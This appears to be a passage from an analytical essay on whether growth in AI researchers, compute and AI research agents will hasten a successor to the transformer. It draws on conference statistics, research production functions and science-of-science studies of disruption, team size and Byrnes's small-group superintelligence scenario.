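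By July 2026, nine months after the paper, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The best-funded developers had closed the gap by improving general-purpose models before anyone knew what the recursive approach could do with a thousand times more compute. A challenger that does well on a small machine may therefore have only a few months to attract the people and chips it needs while its result is still impressive.

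## What a larger research workforce does to the speed of discovery

AI research has far more people than it had in 2017, which might help it find the transformer's successor faster. Scott Alexander made this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in May 2026. He accepts that discoveries may get harder as a field uses up the easiest ones, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He also thinks the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace for a science and that AI systems will be able to contribute too, so he expects the next big advance to come sooner than the gaps between past ones suggest.

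The gaps between landmarks on Alexander's own list shrink rather than staying constant. The list runs from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024, with gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. This looks like acceleration, but the later advances also look smaller, and people who list a field's landmarks tend to remember recent ones in more detail. The list leaves out backpropagation, for example, which would split the longest gap roughly in half.

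### How fast the field is growing

The usual way to measure the field's growth is to count submissions to three big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR. Attendance and the number of reviewers are closer to a count of people. The NeurIPS figures in the table come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). ICML's 2025 submission figure comes from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and the remaining figures come from fact sheets by ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026).

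| Measure | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS submissions | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |
| ICML submissions | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 104% |
| ICLR submissions | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% |
| ICLR reviewers | 18,325 (2025) | 21,674 (2026) | 18% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 1,354 (2010) | 8,008 (2017) | 29% |
| ICML attendance in person | 2,429 (2017) | 20,456 (2026) | 27% |
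| ICLR attendance, including online | 1,950 (2018) | 9,954 (2026) | 23% |

The number of papers has recently grown much faster than the number of people. ICLR received 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025, but had only 18% more reviewers and 11% fewer participants. Attendance is an unreliable measure over a single year because it depends on where the conference is held. ICML had a little over 8,000 participants in Vancouver in 2025, then sold out in Seoul with more than 20,000.

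AI tools account for some of the extra papers. In a post about its rules for 2027, ICLR noted that much of the field's growth came before these tools were good enough to matter, but that they can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't check the claims. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the conference's reviewing committee, and around 40% of those had authors who had submitted more than one such paper. Papers without a committee member that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with one, though some were excellent.

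ICLR (2026) reported that authors withdrew 5,042 papers, about a quarter of all submissions, before a decision in the 2026 review process. The organisers rejected another 779 without full review, some because they cited publications that don't exist.

Researchers can also turn one piece of work into several papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain about "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. Authors also often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, where the papers are counted again. If each conference accepts 27% of submissions and authors submit each paper until it is accepted, up to three times, 100 papers produce about 226 submissions. Resubmission makes the field look larger than it is, but it exaggerates the field's growth only if authors are resubmitting more often than before.

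A reasonable guess is that the number of people in the field has grown by 20% to 30% a year, doubling about every three or four years. This is very fast for a science, but the fast growth began before the transformer. NeurIPS attendance grew by 29% a year in the seven years before the transformer, about as fast as ICML attendance has grown since.

### The research production function

Economists describe the relationship between researchers and discoveries with a research production function:

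growth in ideas = d × Rᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

R is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas, measured by something like the efficiency of the technology. The constant d sets the overall pace. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If a is 0.5, doubling it multiplies growth by only about 1.4, because people duplicate one another's work. If b is above zero, discoveries become harder to make as the field advances.

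For progress to continue at a steady rate, the gain from extra researchers has to cancel the rise in difficulty. This happens when

growth rate of A = (a/b) × growth rate of R

The equation makes Alexander's premise more precise. A workforce that grows at a steady rate eventually produces progress at a steady rate, and advances come faster only if the workforce grows faster than before. Attendance at the big conferences grew at a similar rate before and after 2017, so growth in the number of human researchers alone gives little reason to expect shorter gaps between advances.

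*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that discoveries get harder. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law, but the paper finds that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A 2017 working-paper version defines research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. For chips, research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Because density grew at a steady 35% a year, the number of researchers must have risen by about 6.8% a year, so each doubling took about 15% more of them than the one before.

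Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and by a similar amount for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85% of the individual companies studied.

The chip industry is a good example of what Alexander describes. Its growing workforce kept the time between doublings constant while the work got harder. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so quickly because the industry added researchers so quickly. A field that expands fast uses up its easier ideas sooner, so the fall in productivity doesn't necessarily mean that a smaller workforce would have struggled as much.

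Chip density also measures improvement along one line of technology, whereas the transformer started a new line. Perhaps each design gets harder to improve while new designs remain as easy to find as ever. Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility for the whole economy, where steam power gave way to electricity and later to semiconductors. If new lines had fully made up for the decline within old ones, overall research productivity would have stayed constant. But from the 1930s to the 2000s, US research effort rose by a factor of 23 while economic productivity grew no faster, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. This makes it less likely that new architectures have stayed equally easy to find, though a national average is weak evidence about one kind of invention.

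### Estimates for AI

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same function to AI. It uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, and assumes that research effort, which includes compute as well as people, triples each year. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

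These figures make a/b equal to 1, compared with about 5 for chips. Each doubling of AI efficiency would then take about twice as much research effort as the one before, rather than the 15% more implied by the ratio for chips. The estimate depends heavily on how fast AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite figures ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for everything developers do to improve a model. If effort still triples each year, each doubling takes 6.5 times as much effort as the last at the low end and 1.4 times at the high end.

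The result also depends on who counts as a researcher. If the relevant workforce is everyone who attends the big conferences, and it grows by 25% a year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency gives an a/b of about 5, the same as for chips. This estimate leaves out the growth in compute, so it probably makes AI research look too easy. In all the estimates b is above zero, so extra researchers are partly making up for harder problems.

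### Two illustrations with made-up numbers

Suppose an advance has difficulty D and R researchers make progress towards it at a rate of Rᵃ. The time they need is

T = D / Rᵃ

With a = 0.5, an advance that is twice as hard needs four times as many researchers to arrive in the same time, because √4 is 2. To arrive in half the time, it needs progress four times as fast and therefore sixteen times as many researchers. If nobody duplicated anyone else's work, a would be 1 and the multiples of researchers needed would be two and four.

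ICML attendance has grown 8.4-fold since 2017. If the number of researchers grew as much and a is 0.5, progress is about 2.9 times as fast, so the field could make an advance about 2.9 times as hard as the transformer in the time the transformer took. With 2025 attendance instead, the factor is 1.8. This much growth can offset a moderate rise in difficulty, but it can't also make the next advance arrive several times sooner.

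The calculation assumes that the extra people are looking for the next architecture. Suppose instead that a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 people while the share working on challengers falls from 20% to 2%. The number working on challengers stays at 200, so if the next advance is twice as hard as the last, they will need twice as long to find it. With a = 0.5, the field would need 800 people on challengers, or 8% of the total, to find it in the same time as the last one.

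Nobody has measured the real share, though Kitcher's model suggests it may have fallen while returns on transformers were high. Alexander's premise works for AI progress as a whole, since any useful improvement counts, but is weaker for replacing the transformer.

The other 9,800 people can still help by writing software that the explorers can use, building harder benchmarks and finding out where transformers fail. In the production function, this work would raise d for the explorers, so 200 of them today may achieve more than 200 did ten years ago. But the majority also keeps improving the transformer, and a challenger has to beat the improved version.

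### Is compute the real limit?

Researchers need chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If a shortage of chips is limiting research, hiring more people may speed it up very little.

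Economists can roughly estimate how much researchers contribute from what companies spend on them. A company that divides its budget well spends more on inputs that contribute more, so an input's share of the budget indicates how strongly research effort responds to it. In a 2024 estimate, researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training AI models. If the same share applies to research in general, 10% more researchers with the same chips would raise research effort by about 3%. Ten times as many researchers would multiply it by about 2.2 (the cube root of ten) if the share stayed constant.

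The second figure assumes that people can partly make up for missing chips, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, the extra researchers will mostly wait for their turn to use it. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out in 2025 how far researchers and compute can replace each other, but according to Cunningham and colleagues their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also suggest a more expensive experiment in which companies give teams random amounts of each.

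The field's compute is growing much faster than its number of researchers, so the average researcher has more of it each year. But companies own most of it, and a new doctoral student may have access to only a handful of chips. Compute therefore limits the total amount of research less than it limits the universities and small groups most likely to try something unusual.

It may also limit which ideas anyone can recognise as good. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress in AI algorithms was worth more at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

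C = min(A, T) × T

where C is a model's capabilities, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows too. A brilliant architecture might already exist in such a world, and nobody would be able to tell.

But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they had more compute each year and were looking for ways to use it. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues call this "directed technical change". The field could then still find a successor despite a shortage of compute, though a different one.

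Inventing an architecture probably depends more on people than on compute, while proving that it works at scale depends more on compute. The transformer's experiments used little compute, so a shortage of it can hardly have delayed the idea, but one could easily delay the next architecture because new methods now take much more compute to develop.

### AI agents as extra researchers

AI agents could add to the research workforce much faster than universities can train people. These agents are language models that can plan a task, write code and run it, and companies already use them heavily. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff surveyed at Anthropic estimated that the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive.

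These are self-reports from companies that sell the models. In an early 2026 survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved since then, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save them.

Anthropic has also compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Agents now generally beat people on optimisation problems when people have 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging.

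AI could speed up AI research in a loop, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of people or chips. It happens when

(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

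The return to research is a/b, which they put at 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the score, so the third term is 6.5. Each extra point would then have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools did not clearly benefit engineers. If engineers are now four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely too high, but they expect each new point to add more as models improve. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

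That conclusion is sensitive to the estimates behind it. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But a twofold gain in productivity, the top of METR's range, gives only about 4% per point. AI research is probably not self-sustaining yet and may be getting closer, but the data are too poor to say more.

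Alexander's argument requires only that agents add research effort faster than discoveries get harder, not that the process become a self-sustaining loop. But agents run on the same kind of chips that experiments use, so a company that doubles its number of agents has to buy more chips or run fewer experiments. Adding agents may therefore make a shortage of compute worse even if it solves a shortage of people.

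### Do agents find new architectures?

The clearest measurement of what agents add is from a METR study that Cunningham and three others published in July 2026. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, the team estimated that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more. The result for agents comes from a single run, so exactly where their progress stops is uncertain.

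Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare agents' search for ideas to picking apples. Agents quickly take the fruit they can reach, and further searching then yields very little. If this is generally true, running many more agents of the same quality won't help a field much once its easy ideas are gone. More capable agents might find harder ideas, and agents are improving quickly.

The speedrun also favors refinement, because anyone can quickly check whether a change makes a small model train faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with architectures, which take many. They present this as reasoning from first principles and haven't tested it.

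The Evolved Transformer offers some evidence that limited compute can hold back the search for better designs. It came from an earlier automated search and lost its small advantage as models grew. The search didn't have enough compute to test its designs at the scale where the difference would matter. An agent with a small compute budget would have the same problem, however capable it was.

Faster refinement also has limits. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost $1 million each, and agents make one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million, and further work on the cheaper step can save at most another $10,000. Some components can also be improved only so far. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that die down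 unless AI also starts to improve the parts it wasn't helping with.

Agents' judgement about what to work on is harder to assess. In a 2025 study, more than 100 language researchers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. But ICLR's organisers, who see thousands of submissions, think current AI systems have poor taste in research questions. Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste and execution when they tried to get AI to carry out four research projects on its own. An idea can seem good and still fail, so the researchers' high ratings are weak evidence that agents could choose a promising new architecture.

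An AI agent could still find a successor to the transformer by accident. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from much less data and keeps learning while in use. That would be more like a new learning method than a refinement. Companies could make the question easier to settle by publishing what share of their technical advances comes from AI and which kinds of algorithm benefit most.

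Agents might also increase exploration by taking over refinement. A researcher who tunes transformers will find it harder to get credit if an agent can do the same work for a few hundred dollars. In Kitcher's model, credit-seekers move to the challenger in large numbers when the dominant approach's prospects fall. Cheap agents could prompt a similar move even while transformers keep improving, although each improvement would also raise the standard a challenger has to beat.

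## Studies of large fields and small teams

A larger workforce also writes more papers, and at some point there may be too many for anyone to read. New ideas could then get less attention, which would cancel some of the benefit of having more people. Researchers who study science statistically have looked for this effect and tested whether small teams do more original work than large ones. Their data cover tens of millions of papers, few of them about AI.

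### Too many papers to read

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The papers came from the Web of Science database, which sorts them into 241 subjects, including AI. They found that when researchers publish more papers in a subject in a year, a larger share of new citations goes to papers that are already famous. Their main example is electrical engineering.

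| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The list of the most-cited papers also changes less in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's is about 0.25 when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. (A correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed.) In the largest fields, the top papers' yearly citations hold steady, while those of papers just outside the top 1% fall by about 17% a year.

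Chu and Evans suggest two mechanisms. First, readers and reviewers who can't keep up with new papers judge each one by how it relates to papers everyone already knows. Authors learn to present their work as an extension of a famous paper, and ideas that can't be presented this way are less likely to be published, read or cited. Consistent with this, even veteran researchers cite the famous papers more often in years when their field publishes a lot. Second, new ideas compete for attention. An idea normally spreads from reader to reader, but when hundreds arrive at once, readers move on to others before it has spread far.

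New papers can still break through in a large field, but they have to do it quickly. Among papers from 1980 that ever reached the top 0.1% of their field, the median time to get there was about nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. This fits how quickly AlexNet and the transformer spread. It is a disadvantage for a challenger that needs years of gradual improvement, although diffusion models survived five years of neglect.

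The main weakness is that fields usually grow as they age. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider that a young field may try several directions, find a fruitful one and grow because of it. Success would then cause both the growth and the concentration of citations. They find that size matters even after adjusting for time, but they can't rule this explanation out. The rankings may also be stable partly because top papers in a large field have far more citations, so chance variation is less likely to change their order.

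A field can also progress while its most-cited paper stays the same. The most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant. The article describes a way to measure protein, and people cite it because they use the method. Similarly, even AI researchers trying to replace the transformer cite "Attention Is All You Need".

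### The disruption index

A citation count can't show whether a paper replaced earlier work or added to it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a measure for this in 2017, now usually called the disruption index. It sorts later papers into three groups:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. D is 1 if later papers cite the paper but never its references, and −1 if every later paper that cites either the paper or its references cites both. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and those with negative scores developmental.

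A hypothetical paper on a new architecture is cited by 60 later papers that cite none of its references and by 20 that cite at least one of them, while another 120 cite only the references. Its score is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2. If it had also cited a popular paper that is cited by ten of those 60 and by 300 papers not already counted, N_F would fall to 50, N_B would rise to 30 and N_R would rise to 420. The same research would then score 20 / 500, or 0.04, which is four fifths lower.

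Chu and Evans also used this index. When a field published 1,000 papers a year, about 8.8% of them scored in the top 5% of all papers for disruption. The share fell to 3.6% at 10,000 papers and 0.6% at 100,000. These shares amount to 88, 360 and 600 papers, so a field a hundred times larger produced about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. The total probably matters more than the share for finding a successor to the transformer. In the research production function, a sevenfold gain from a hundredfold increase corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4, so these figures suggest that growth in a field brings steeply diminishing returns rather than harm.

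### Do small teams disrupt?

Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They found that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology, while large teams tend to develop them. In their 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which used a somewhat smaller dataset, solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Ten-person teams more often wrote highly cited papers, but these mostly developed ideas that were already prominent.

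Some of this difference arises because small and large teams contain different people who work on different subjects. When Wu and colleagues compared the same author's papers from teams of different sizes and adjusted for topic, nearly two thirds of the difference remained. They also found that small teams drew on older and less popular work, and waited longer for recognition. Large teams often built on small teams' successes later, much as OpenAI and Google did with diffusion models.

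Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that funders should behave more like venture capitalists than big banks and support many small, largely disconnected efforts. In the preprint, however, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. Perhaps reviewers choose cautious proposals, or perhaps a team that has promised a particular result can't easily change direction. Either way, giving grants to small teams may not lead to much disruption.

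The result held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included engineering and computer science, the field most relevant to this question. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their data, which cover only journal articles, while computer scientists publish their important work at conferences. That explanation is sensible, but it means the journal data can't confirm the pattern for AI. The software data come closer to doing so, since larger teams' projects were less disruptive there too, but they are crude. A "citation" meant that a core member of one project had copied another project's code, and 69% of the projects had the maximum disruption score of 1.

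### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting the citations each received in its first five years. Average scores fell steeply in every broad field between 1945 and 2010.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the fall to missing data. If the database has no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are both zero, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1 once it is cited. Old records lack references more often than new ones, so average scores fall as record-keeping improves. A plotting bug left 972,161 papers with perfect scores out of the 2023 study's histogram, but its averages still included them. Holst and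 colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers listed without references in SciSciNet, a public database, and found references in 93.

They repeated the analysis on 1.7 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010, the nearest thing to a test on AI. More than 180,000 of these papers had perfect scores, and 85% of those had no recorded references. Without them, the decline in computer science disappeared.

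Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' data were worse than their own. About 20% of the papers they could check in the critics' sample weren't research, and the full sample included 26 Dr. Seuss books and 456 *For Dummies* guides. They also showed that, even excluding papers without references, disruption still falls by about 15 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

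Both sides can be partly right, judging by the critics' own regression table. In SciSciNet, the estimated fall in the index by 2011 was 0.16 without an adjustment for missing references and 0.04 with it, so missing references would account for about three quarters of the fall. For patents, the adjustment reduced the estimated fall from 0.37 to 0.16. The critics also seem to have softened their claim. Their phrase "hidden drivers" had become "can partially drive" by the time of Park, Leahey and Funk's published response, *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026).

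Longer reference lists may still explain some of the remaining decline. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average reference section in a computer science paper grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. As the invented paper illustrates, this growth can lower the index even if the research is as original as before.

### Does the team-size result survive?

The objection about missing references does little to weaken the finding on team size. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, left out every paper with fewer than five references and still found lower scores for larger teams. They argue that longer reference lists explain the lower scores. Larger teams cite more, and the average score falls steeply as the list grows to about 30 references, regardless of team size.

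To correct for this, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors. The pattern then reversed, with larger teams scoring higher. This is a good reason to be cautious about the index, but the correction may go too far. A single author with ten references has presumably listed the ten that matter most. Randomly cutting a list of 40 to ten will often remove the predecessor the paper depended on, making the paper look more disruptive than it was.

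Huang and Xie also proposed a measure that calculates the index separately for each reference and averages the results. By this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They then tested how well each measure distinguishes famous papers from ordinary ones, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen famous paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

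| Set of famous papers | Papers tested | Disruption index | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The second row matters most for AI. Test of Time awards go to papers that proved important years later, and the disruption index barely distinguishes them from ordinary papers.

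Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, and two colleagues replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They give the example of a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms. Another group had just made one from rubidium, so the sodium paper mostly extended a discovery, although it later contributed to a Nobel Prize. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new measure.

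Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 50. Even if all 50 papers citing that reference also cite the main paper, the pair scores (950 − 50) / 1,000, or 0.90. Any obscure reference therefore raises the average, and a long reference list usually contains many of them. The new measure also seems to partly detect fame, because a highly cited paper scores well against any less-cited reference. That would help it identify prizewinners even if their work wasn't disruptive. Huang and Xie define a version that gives popular references more weight, which should reduce the problem, but their main results use the simple average.

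Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists. Teams were more likely than single authors to have scores in the lowest 5%, especially teams of ten or more. This is good evidence that large teams are more likely to do strongly developmental work, but the comparison covers only the bottom of the scale, so it doesn't show whether small teams do more of the most disruptive work.

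*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, supports the 2019 result more strongly. Alexander Petersen and colleagues had found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after adjusting for references and citations. Lin, Li and Wu reproduced this with five years of citations, but the effect turned negative when they counted ten or more. They think small teams' work takes longer to catch on. If so, anyone judging today's challengers by their first few years of citations will tend to underrate the small teams.

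The small-team advantage is plausible but unsettled, because the result depends on how one corrects for reference lists. These studies also count only the people on each team, so they provide no evidence about the effect of community size.

### When a leader dies

The deaths of eminent scientists offer a cleaner test of whether established researchers keep newcomers out, because the timing of an early death is usually unrelated to the state of the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin identified 452 leading life scientists who had died while still active. They used software that finds related articles to define the small fields each had worked in, then compared these fields with similar ones whose leaders were still alive.

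After a field's leader died, the leader's collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the leader published about 8% more. Within several years, the newcomers had made up for the lost papers. Their work drew on different literature and was unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of the newcomers came from outside the field and had not been the leader's direct competitors.

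The study found little sign that leaders had used power over journals and grants to block rivals, since few of them held such power when they died. It seems more likely that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure in that person's own field. Newcomers were also slower to arrive where the leader's former collaborators were close-knit or controlled funding. A field can therefore be closed to outsiders without anyone deliberately keeping them out, and it can stay closed after its leader dies.

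An 8% rise is modest, and the study covers only life sciences, where researchers depend heavily on grants and expert review. The transformer also has no single leader in this sense. Several of its inventors have left Google to start companies, and some of the most famous people in AI, including Yann LeCun, openly encourage others to look for alternatives. The cost of competing with companies that own most of the chips is more likely to deter newcomers, and no one's departure would lower it.

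### How much of this applies to AI

AI papers usually appear online before anyone reviews them, so a conservative reviewer can delay a new architecture but can't hide it. Readers still have to find it among tens of thousands of others. Benchmarks help because a reader with no time to study an unfamiliar design can quickly see that it beat the transformer. A blog post about Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021), calls their hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for breakthroughs that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning.

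This exception wouldn't help a challenger whose advantage appears only at large scale, because a small laboratory couldn't check it. Overloaded readers would probably fall back on what they know, as Chu and Evans describe, and so stay with the transformer.

A small community may give new ideas some protection. Fifty groups working on state-space models can read each other's papers even if the rest of the field doesn't, so they have time to improve an idea before it competes for everyone's attention. Chu and Evans accept that progress may happen within such communities, but the 241 subjects they studied are too broad to reveal it.

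The transformer only partly fits either kind of study. It came out of an already large field and displaced the established method within about two and a half years, so a field's size alone doesn't prevent a change of architecture. Its team was small compared with the groups that build today's leading models, but not by the standards of these studies. Huang and Xie found an average of 6.45 authors on Nobel-winning papers, against 2.22 on comparable ordinary ones, and the transformer paper had eight. The AlexNet paper, with three authors, and the papers that introduced diffusion models, with two to four each, fit the small-team pattern better.

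Some evidence suggests that AI has gone against the general trend. Park and colleagues cite studies that found rising disruption scores in AI, which they say is to be expected in a young, fast-changing field. But a young field also has fewer well-known predecessors for later papers to cite, so its scores could be high for that reason alone.

The newest work on originality compares the text of papers instead of their citations. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) searched more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, including machine learning, for passages that closely matched the meaning of text from the previous five years. They compared each paper with the same number of earlier ones, so growth in the literature couldn't produce more matches. The share of text that matched was steady at about 0.43% from 2015 to 2020, then rose to 1.34% in 2025. In a separate check on AI papers,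 the share rose from about 0.12% to 0.34%, but the pool of earlier papers also grew.

More than 98% of the average paper still had no close match, and people who use the same AI tools to write may describe different ideas in similar words. Doron-Arad and Mossel therefore used a language model to identify pairs of matching passages that made essentially the same scientific point. There were 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with about 26 a year before 2021. This suggests that papers are repeating ideas as well as wording, but the evidence concerns single passages. A paper could repeat a standard account of attention in its introduction and still propose a new architecture to replace attention.

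## Whether a small group could find and develop the successor alone

Small groups found diffusion models and kept neural network research going, but large companies turned both into widely used products. Some people expect the next change to be different, and think a few researchers could take a new method from an obscure demonstration to a system far more capable than humans before others had time to join in.

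### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, makes a detailed case for this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects a different learning method, similar to the brain's, to get there. In his scenario, researchers experimenting with toy models find this method and post their papers and code online, but almost everyone ignores it until it does something language models can't. After that, he guesses, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work.

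Thirty person-years is two years of work for 15 people, but the estimate covers only the last stage of the work. Byrnes thinks the earlier work is very hard, and notes that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars on it. He hopes they fail, because he expects the result to be catastrophic. He therefore has no product to promote, although his research on making brain-like AI safe matters most if he is right.

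Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, that start out random and learn nearly everything. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet one brain design produced farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. He thinks nobody has found it, because theories of the cortex contradict one another and simulations based on them do nothing useful.

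The brain shows that a physical system can learn this way, but it's weaker evidence that a few people could work out how. The genome holds about 750 megabytes. If only 1% of that described how the brain learns, that part would still be as long as roughly 200,000 lines of code, while a programmer can write a basic transformer in a few hundred. The true figure may be much smaller, but the size of the genome doesn't establish that.

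Byrnes also expects the method to need very little compute. He thinks it could surpass today's language models with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do that in about two months, for around $42,000 at $3 per chip-hour. He guesses that the method would need even less, perhaps what a single gaming GPU could do in many months. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system.

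He doesn't defend this guess in the essay, except to say that it comes from his views about what the brain computes. It is also a far bolder claim than predicting another breakthrough as large as the transformer. A method that did more than GPT-4 with a thousandth of the compute would have a compute-equivalent gain of over 1,000, while the highest extrapolated estimate for the transformer is 352. Byrnes is right that a new learning method could follow a completely different scaling curve, but that curve could also start out worse.

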